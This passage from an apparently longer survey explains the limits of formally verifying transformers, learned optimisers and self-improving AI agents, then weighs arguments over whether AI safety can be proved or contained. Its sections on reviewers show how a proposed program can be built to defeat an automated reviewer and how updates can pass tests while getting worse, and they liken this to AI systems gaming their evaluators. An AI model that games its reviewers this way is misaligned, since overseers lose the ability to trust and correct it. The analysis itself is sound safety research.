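Further layers can multiply by further counts, and ReLU units can add and subtract the products. Terms with fewer factors would be divided by a smaller power of the text's length, so the transformer multiplies them by the end marker's share of the text, which is 1 divided by the length, to give all terms the same denominator. The transformer can therefore check whether the letter counts in a text make a given polynomial zero. It accepts at least one text if and only if the polynomial has a zero in non-negative integers, and by Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be split into quadratic ones with extra variables. For example, x³ = y becomes z = x² and y = xz.

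The construction sets no fixed limit on precision, but the number of bits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Training can also produce this sort of counting. Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's. For each k from 1 to 5, accuracy was about 99 per cent on texts of up to 500 symbols, the lengths used in training. On texts of 501 to 1,000 symbols, it was between 94 and 97 per cent.

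### Proofs about particular transformers

Even when a property is undecidable in general, it can sometimes be proved for a particular program. Jiang and colleagues worked with C-RASP, a small programming language for counting symbols that matches much of what transformers can learn. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any text at all is also undecidable. They used simulated annealing to look for a simpler program equivalent to a given one, and passed each candidate to Kind2, a program that tries to prove the two equivalent. If Kind2 found a text on which they differed, the researchers added it to the examples guiding the next search. For 15 of 18 test languages, the method found a program and proved it equivalent within 300 seconds. For correctly nested brackets, it needed 21 rounds, with 28 seconds of searching and 42 of proving. The annealing isn't guaranteed to find an equivalent program,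 but any program that Kind2 proves equivalent matches the original on texts of every length.

Another way is to limit the inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied the part of a language model that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The model was about the size of GPT-2 (2019). Somani proved that this part chooses correctly on 1,280 fixed prompts, and still does under any small disturbance of certain internal numbers. Running the model on each prompt would have been enough to check the choices, but there are infinitely many possible disturbances, so covering them all requires a proof. To make the proof possible, Somani rebuilt the model, replacing some of its attention with short programs that a person can read. The result therefore does not cover the original model, and the rebuilt one makes a mistake on at least one prompt outside the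 list.

### Text without a length limit

A transformer that reads a text once always stops, because it has a fixed number of layers. When language models generate text, however, they add each new symbol to the text and read the result again. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), if the number of generated symbols is polynomial in the length of the prompt, transformers with a type of hard attention can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. With no limit on the generated text, they can simulate any Turing machine.

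The generated text serves as the machine's memory. At each step the transformer writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. For example, after two steps, the record for the tile-puzzle machine that turns 01 into 10 is "write 1, move right" and "write 0, move left". The moves cancel out, so the head is back on the starting cell, where the machine wrote 1 in its first step. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax attention is also enough, which settled an open question.

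Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape. A transformer that simulates one has fixed weights and takes the program as its prompt. No algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether this transformer will ever stop. If we treat the first part of the prompt as the program and the rest as its input, Rice's theorem also applies.

Agents that write and run code are general for a simpler reason, which is that users can ask them for any program. Suppose an agent faithfully carries out every such request, and a user asks for the optimiser A, which is always optimal if and only if M halts on w. A procedure that could decide, for every request, whether the agent will deliver an always-optimal optimiser would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. The same limit would apply to a perfectly reliable human programmer, because it comes from the requests.

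### Is everything decidable on real hardware?

Real language models have a limited context window, the longest text they can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention a window of 256,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. All the questions above are decidable for such a model if it has no other memory that can grow, because one could in principle run it on every text that fits in the window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length.

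The objection is correct, and sometimes the limit alone determines the answer. The transformer with the 20-bit counter accepts only texts about 23 million symbols long. With a window of 256,000, it would reject every text it could read, so the claim that it rejects every input, which is false without the limit, would become true.

A length limit also makes failures easier to certify. If a transformer accepts a text that fits in the window, the text is a certificate that takes one run to check. The emptiness problem is then in NP, if we measure time against the size of the window as well as the model. It is still NP-hard, because the text can list truth values and the transformer can check whether they satisfy a formula. Finite windows therefore reduce the difficulty for transformers to that of ReLU networks, for which tools answer many questions but run out of time on others. If an agent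 can also store files and run indefinitely, the limit helps less, since even predicting a local search with limited memory can be PSPACE-hard.

As with local search, these worst-case results do not show that any particular model is hard to verify. For a language model with billions of weights, the more basic obstacle is size. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights.

### Networks trained to optimise

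Some networks take a problem instance and directly return a solution. One group of questions in the competition concerns networks that do this for running a power grid. Given the demand at each point of the grid, the network predicts which generator settings and voltages will meet that demand at the lowest cost. It returns a prediction almost at once, much faster than an exact solver, but the prediction may violate the grid's physical limits.

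Each question is whether the worst violation of a limit stays within a tolerance for every demand in a small region around a known case. The questions cover the balance of power at each point, the load on each line, and the limits on generators and voltages. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions, proving 62 and finding counterexamples to six. Each proof guarantees this property of a learned optimiser for infinitely many instances. The proofs do not cover cost, so a network that passes every check could still use more fuel than necessary.

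Checking cost would require comparing the network's solution with an optimum that nobody has computed. The tool could treat an alternative solution as extra input, then search for a demand and a valid alternative for which the network's solution costs more than 1.05 times as much. If none existed, the network's performance ratio would be at most 1.05 throughout the region, provided its own solutions were valid. This search would be harder because the alternative solution adds many inputs and the equations governing the grid involve sines and cosines.

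Other learned optimisers improve a solution step by step. Gradient descent follows a fixed formula, but a trained update rule uses a small network that takes the current gradient and some history and returns the next change. People mostly use such rules to train other networks. The program is then the update rule, and each input is a training task, including the network, the data and the starting weights. There are infinitely many tasks, and most differ from those the rule was trained on.

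In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained a rule called VeLO, using about 4,000 months of computing time on the company's specialised chips. It needed no tuning on many tasks but did poorly on networks much larger than those in its training. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues trained a rule called Celo in 24 hours of computing time on graphics processors. It outperformed carefully tuned standard methods on a varied set of tasks unlike those used to train it. This is good evidence that trained rules can work beyond their training conditions, but it gives no bound for the next task, because the sampling bound in the previous section requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the test tasks.

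For convex problems, a safeguard can provide a guarantee whatever the weights are. Howard Heaton, Xiaohan Chen, Zhangyang Wang and Wotao Yin developed such a method. It needs a standard algorithm that provably converges, and it measures the error at a point by how far one step of that algorithm would move it. A simple version starts with the initial error as its threshold and repeats these steps:

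1. Compute the point that the trained rule proposes, and measure the error there.
2. If the error is at most 0.9 times the threshold, accept the point and multiply the threshold by 0.9.
3. Otherwise, discard the proposal and take one step of the standard algorithm.

Steps of the standard algorithm never increase this error. If the method accepts infinitely many proposals, the threshold and the error both tend to zero. After 44 accepted proposals, for example, the error is below 1 per cent of its initial value. If the method accepts only finitely many, it eventually runs only the standard algorithm, which converges. This method checks every step, whereas the wrapper in the previous section compared two finished answers. A bad rule can still waste time, because the method computes each proposal before rejecting it.

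Training can also adjust only a few numbers in an algorithm and leave its form unchanged. In 2025 Rajiv Sambharya and colleagues trained the step sizes and momentum of gradient methods, using performance estimation during training to limit how badly the methods could perform in the worst case. The trained method has a proved bound on its performance after a fixed number of steps for every problem in a stated class, and training makes it faster on the problems its users expect.

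### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can also write the optimiser as ordinary code. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model writes versions of a short function, another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go into the next prompt. This is a form of genetic programming in which the language model does the mutation and crossover.

One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. It developed a heuristic on instances with 5,000 items whose sizes came from a single distribution. On instances with 100,000 items from the same distribution, the heuristic used 0.03 per cent more bins than a lower bound. Best fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79 per cent more than the lower bound.

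In 2025, Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart ran a much wider test, comparing several bin-packing heuristics written by language models with simple older rules on a large collection of benchmark instances. Most of the new heuristics did not generalise well, while the older rules did. The FunSearch heuristic had still worked on instances twenty times as large, so larger instances are apparently less of a problem than a different mix of items. Anyone who wants to use such a heuristic should therefore test it on their own instances.

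AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can change whole programs. One of the heuristics it found assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google reported that this heuristic recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. This figure comes from actual use, so it is useful evidence about similar workloads but much weaker evidence about others.

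A proof can extend such results to every size. Later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In some cases, it turned solutions for a few sizes into a general formula. The search had tested only finitely many cases, but other AI systems then helped to prove that the formula always works.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in the verification competition, was written with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions, and the organisers found no wrong answers. Users can check its 1,161 counterexamples without reading its code. The other 1,947 answers report that no counterexample exists, so users have to trust the program or compare its answers with those of other tools.

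### Properties that someone can write down

Every guarantee in this section is about an exactly stated property, and stating the property can be harder than proving it. Bollig points out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that if we could, we would probably not need a network to recognise one. Verification tools therefore check related properties, such as whether small changes to a picture leave the answer the same. This property does not guarantee correct answers, because a network that calls every picture a cat also has it.

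Guarantees are easier to obtain for optimisers, because each problem instance defines what counts as a valid solution and how to measure its quality. If the optimiser is also a small network on a bounded region, or a trained rule with a safeguard, users can know something about every result before they run it. There is no such guarantee about everything a general agent might do if it accepts any request. But if the agent can only propose round trips to a wrapper with a proven fallback, the wrapper's guarantee holds however unpredictable the agent is.

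## What follows for automated improvement and for claims about AI safety?

A wrapper with a proven fallback protects its users only as long as nobody replaces the wrapper. Some AI agents now propose changes to their own code, prompts and tools, and another program, the reviewer, decides which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no reviewer can accept all the real improvements and reject all other updates for every program. Other researchers have used similar arguments to conclude that nobody can verify the safety of a general AI system, but their critics dispute this.

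### A reviewer that accepts every improvement and nothing else

Let p be the current program and q a proposed replacement. The reviewer V is a program that reads the text of both, always stops, and answers "accept" or "reject". Each program also has a true score, which need not be computable. V is sound if every q it accepts scores higher than p, and complete if it accepts every q that scores higher than p. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a reviewer that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

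Moser and colleagues prove that no reviewer has both properties, even for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so that its score is 0. A program can obtain its own text, so we can write a program q that does the following:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

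V always stops, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has missed an improvement, so V is not complete.

As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, scoring higher than p is a non-trivial semantic property of q. The same holds for any score that depends only on the output a program gives for each input, as long as some program scores higher than another. Their proof also produces a specific program that defeats a given reviewer, and they compare it to AI systems that learn to satisfy their evaluators instead of their users. The comparison is loose, because gaming a test usually means exploiting a difference between the test and the goal, whereas q only has to predict the reviewer's verdict.

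Moser and colleagues' second theorem covers a task that looks easier. A searcher receives a program that generates a list of proposals, and whose code it may read. It only has to return one improvement if the list contains any, and otherwise report that there is none. They construct a list that begins with a program r and then repeats p for ever. The program r runs the searcher on this list, outputs 0 if the searcher picks r, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks r, then r is no better than p. If it does not, r is an improvement, and the searcher has either reported that there is none or returned p instead.

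This proof depends on the searcher always stopping. A searcher that was allowed to run forever could run all the proposals in parallel and wait for one to output 1. On this list, it would wait for r while r waited for it, and neither would finish. So r would score 0, and the searcher would have missed nothing.

### Coin flips and secrecy

No randomised reviewer can give the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every p and q and also stop whatever its coin flips show. Suppose one did. Then there would be a limit to the number of flips it could make on any given pair of programs. (This follows from König's lemma, which says that a tree is finite if every path through it ends and each point has at most two branches.) If the limit were ten flips, a program without coins could try all 1,024 possible sequences, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it was at least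 1/2. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

Keeping the reviewer's code secret makes it harder for anyone to write q, but q still exists. Moser and colleagues therefore describe secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, and they note that a proposer can learn to predict the reviewer from its past decisions. Their theorems do not apply to a reviewer that consults a person, because a person is not a program of the required kind. A person would not necessarily judge updates any better.

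### What step limits restore

The guarantee holds again if the reviewer measures something it can compute. For example, it can run p and each candidate on the input 0 for T steps, and count an output only if it arrives in time. The reviewer considers a fixed number of proposals, with a step limit for generating each one, and returns the first that scores higher than p. With a hundred proposals and limits of a million steps, this takes at most about 200 million simulated steps. Any program the reviewer returns is an improvement in the score under the limit. If the generator produces all its proposals in time, the reviewer will find an improvement whenever the proposals include one.

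The earlier trick fails here because the reviewer needs more than T steps. A candidate that runs the reviewer inside itself can't answer in time, so it scores 0 and rejecting it is correct. The limit may vary from program to program, as long as the reviewer can compute it before the review starts.

A perfect reviewer for this score can still approve a series of updates that make the program worse. Moser and colleagues give a construction that, with six tasks, leads to these four versions of a program:

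| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Score under the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Tasks 1 to 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | Task 1 | Tasks 2 to 5 | Task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | Tasks 1 and 2 | Tasks 3 and 4 | Tasks 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | Tasks 1 to 3 | None | Tasks 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. The reviewer detects only the gain, because the program was already too slow to answer the other task within the time limit. None of the programs predicts or tries to deceive the reviewer.

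This is a real loss only if the user can use late answers. If not, the score under the limit is the true score, and the program has improved. But a firm that plans its routes overnight and tests its planner with a one-minute limit could lose half of its good routes while the test results rise. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. In the example, the late answers come just over T steps after the start, so a slightly larger limit would show the original scoring 6 and the last version 3. However, for any limit fixed in advance, longer delays would hide the same decline.

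Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes a similar failure with growing test sets. Version t of a program is right on the inputs 0 to t and wrong on all larger ones. If the tests for version t are exactly those inputs, every version passes all its tests but is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The example works only if the updates can anticipate the tests. Testing on new instances drawn at random from actual use would show how often the program fails in practice.

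### Accepting only what has a proof

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, gives up completeness to keep soundness. According to *Gödel Machines*, its initial code contains a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe the hardware, the code itself and a utility function, which measures the machine's performance. The machine rewrites any part of its code once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful, meaning better than continuing to search for alternatives. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, but this holds only if the axioms are true. If they describe the hardware or the surroundings wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

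Moser and colleagues point out that any reviewer of this type misses infinitely many improvements. With their simple score, q is better than p if q outputs 1 on the input 0 and p does not. No procedure can confirm every such improvement, because p may fail to output 1 by running for ever, and no procedure can always confirm that. But a computer can list all the proofs that follow from the axioms, and so can list every improvement the reviewer could accept. If the reviewer missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them to the list by hand, and the extended list would confirm every improvement, which is impossible.

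For example, suppose p searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q outputs 1 immediately. Then q is an improvement if and only if the conjecture is true, and the machine cannot switch to q without proving the conjecture.

This caution seems excessive, because q cannot be worse than p. A reviewer could instead accept any q that comes with a record of its run ending in the output 1. With such records, it would accept every improvement and never accept a change for the worse, although some of the new programs would only equal the old ones. This works because a single run can prove that a program has the top score. It would not work if the top score went to programs that always return a shortest round trip, because no finite set of runs can prove that a program always does so. If the axioms are true, some machines M never halt even though this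 cannot be proved from the axioms. The optimiser B built from such an M is always optimal, but the Gödel machine could never prove that B is better than the nearest neighbour rule.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. This is right if humans must also prove their rewrite useful from the same axioms. But people can adopt new axioms, or try a rewrite without a proof and see whether it helps. Some of the rewrites they try may be improvements that the machine has to miss.

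### The argument that nobody can verify safety

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply undecidability to a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. They assume for the sake of argument that harm has been defined precisely, and consider a program that runs a machine M on an input w and then harms people. M itself cannot affect the outside world, so the program does harm if and only if M halts on w. Since no algorithm can decide whether every machine halts on every input, none can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

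Alfonseca and colleagues move from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider such restrictions incompatible with solving problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They add that approximate methods might still determine whether a machine is harmful, with a small but nonzero error rate.

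Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that change themselves, where a computable rule turns each version into the next. If the rule makes some safe program unsafe, then under certain conditions no algorithm can decide, for every version, whether the update preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. On this view, having one AI system supervise another does not help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would also be a general AI and would need checking too.

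### The argument for building what can be proved

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check every AI model. They propose starting from a finite set of models and operations already proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. This gives infinitely many systems, each guaranteed safe by its construction.

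They also describe a filter for any model that always halts. It needs a judge, which is a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The filter runs the model, then runs the judge on the result. If the judge rejects the output, the filter returns a default output that the judge accepts. Every output of the combined system is therefore acceptable, even if the model is a neural network that nobody understands. The filter adds running time and reduces accuracy somewhat when the default replaces a better answer.

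In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Computers would run only such code. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be short, and the one for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines.

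Tegmark and Omohundro do not mention Rice's theorem or the halting problem. Their plan avoids both, because it requires a proof only for the programs that people choose to run. If nobody finds a proof for one design, developers can try another.

The two sides agree on the mathematics of arbitrary programs. This table shows where they part.

| Source | Must a verifier handle every program? | Can useful systems be restricted? | Can the safety property be stated formally? |
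|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Yes, since a superintelligence could run any program | Not if they are to solve the hardest problems | Assumed |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Yes, since a system may change into any other | Yes, but they are no longer general | Assumed |
| Melo and colleagues | No, only those built from proven parts or filtered | Yes | Assumed, though this is the main practical difficulty |
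| Tegmark and Omohundro | No, only those that people run | Yes | Already for some properties, such as computer security |

### Must a verifier handle every program?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies directly to Alfonseca and colleagues. It argues that engineers need to predict only the programs they write, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Similarly, a person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people choose which calculations to do for a reason.

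Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy has to be both sound and complete, like the reviewer that Moser and colleagues proved impossible. A strategy that stops the machine unless there is a proof of safety would prevent harm but also block some harmless actions. The containment theorem does not rule out such a strategy, and most people would call a machine under its control contained.

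For systems that change themselves, Gumbau Mezquita also claims that even someone who knows the current version is safe cannot decide whether the next one will be. This does not follow from the theorem, as an example in the same paper shows. In the example, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input, and the update rule produces programs that return an output for no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so its safety is easy to decide. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, which the claim assumes is known.

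The claim is true for other update rules. Suppose the current version only prints the text of a machine M and an input w, which is harmless. The update replaces it with a program that runs M on w and does harm if M halts. Predicting whether the next version is safe requires solving the halting problem.

Developers can, however, choose an update rule that preserves a guarantee. If a system may replace the unproved optimiser H inside the wrapper W any number of times, but may not alter the rest of W, its behaviour can keep changing indefinitely while its performance ratio on metric instances never exceeds 1.5. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the update rule can avoid the theorem's limits, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement.

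Gumbau Mezquita has a separate objection to Melo and colleagues, based on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Checking one finite computer exhaustively therefore does not lead to a general method for checking safety on all possible finite computers. But a single proof can still cover infinitely many finite cases, as the proof of the 1.5 bound does for lists of cities of every length.

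### Are restricted systems useful enough?

Melo and colleagues require programs to halt, which is a mild restriction because any program with a step limit does so. But their paper's title overstates the result, because halting alone does not make safety decidable. The optimisers B and E always halt, yet no procedure can decide whether all their answers are good. The guarantee comes from the filter, from the proven parts, or from a fixed input size, which makes it possible in principle to test every input.

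The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input. A route planner can return the route found by a proven method, but a program that steers a car in traffic may have no acceptable default, since both braking and continuing can be dangerous.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that every safe system has a proof of its safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a system without a safety proof must have a flaw that a powerful AI could find. This is correct for a fixed finite computer with a precise specification, because a record of every possible run is a proof. But that record can be far too long to write down, so a system can lack a usable proof without having a flaw. The argument fails for computers with unlimited memory,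 since some programs run for ever without any proof that they do.

The plan therefore depends on finding useful systems with short proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, an operating system core that people proved correct with enormous effort. In 2023 they predicted that AI would soon make such work routine. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs about search algorithms and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was open until October 2026, so this part of the forecast looks right.

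Progress on neural networks is slower. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of such networks are too messy. They want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Somani's rebuilt language model, with its proof about quotation marks, was a small step in this direction.

Alfonseca and colleagues do not prove that ending an epidemic requires a system that might run any program. Gumbau Mezquita defines "general" to include unrestricted self-modification, so the conflict between generality and certified safety comes partly from that definition. Neither they nor Gumbau Mezquita show that a restricted system would be too weak to be useful. But nobody has yet built a system that has the abilities of today's leading models and is proven safe.

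### Can anyone write the safety property down?

People who claim that an AI system can be proved safe and people who cite Rice's theorem against them both need a formal definition of safety, but they usually take one for granted. Without it, there is no property to prove or for Rice's theorem to apply to.

Some safety properties are easy to state, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They admit that "Don't harm humans" is much harder, but they see no reason to wait for it, since proofs of simpler properties would already prevent many attacks.

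Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that the broad property has a fixed meaning. Human values differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a similar bond, the same help becomes dangerous. A judge that reads only the request and the answer could not have predicted this. Großmann accepts that narrow requirements, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions, can be specified and sometimes met. Even so, systems that each meet their requirements may cause harm together.

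A specification also has to describe the machine the program runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it gives the attacker access to the system. A proof about the program and the chip's logical design would still be valid, but it would not rule out the attack unless the specification also covered the chip's electrical behaviour.
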